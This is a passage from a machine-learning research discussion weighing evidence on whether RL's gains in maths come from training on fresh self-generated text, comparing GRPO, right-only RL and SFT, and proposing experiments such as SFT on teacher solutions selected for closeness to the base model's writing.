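Several kinds of experiment support the case for fresh, self-generated text, including the four-way comparison on science questions and the SFT runs with new samples each epoch. Most of this evidence concerns forgetting. For maths scores, the closest test is the right-only version of RL, which gained 10.9 points in pass@1 on MATH against GRPO's 13.1, so fresh correct samples were enough for most of GRPO's gain. But the experiment had no SFT run for comparison, and Hou and colleagues found that SFT on a stronger model's solutions could match RL in maths.

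Nobody has yet varied these ingredients together on mathematics. An experiment that did so would train a single base model on a single set of problems, using text from a teacher, the starting model or the current model, each with and without penalties for wrong answers. Every version would get the same number of rollouts and its own best learning rate. The results would need to include pass@1, pass@256 and scores in other subjects, over several runs.

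The most informative experiment to add would be SFT on correct solutions that resemble the base model's own writing but owe nothing to RL. The digit experiment included this kind of SFT, and it beat RL. In maths, the closest equivalent is Hou and colleagues' SFT on text from an RL-trained model, but that text also reflects whatever RL had discovered. Researchers could instead have a teacher write many correct solutions to each problem and keep those to which the base model assigns the highest probability. If SFT on these solutions matched RL, closeness to the base model's writing would be enough to explain RL's advantage, whereas if it fell short, RL's own search would be the more likely explanation.
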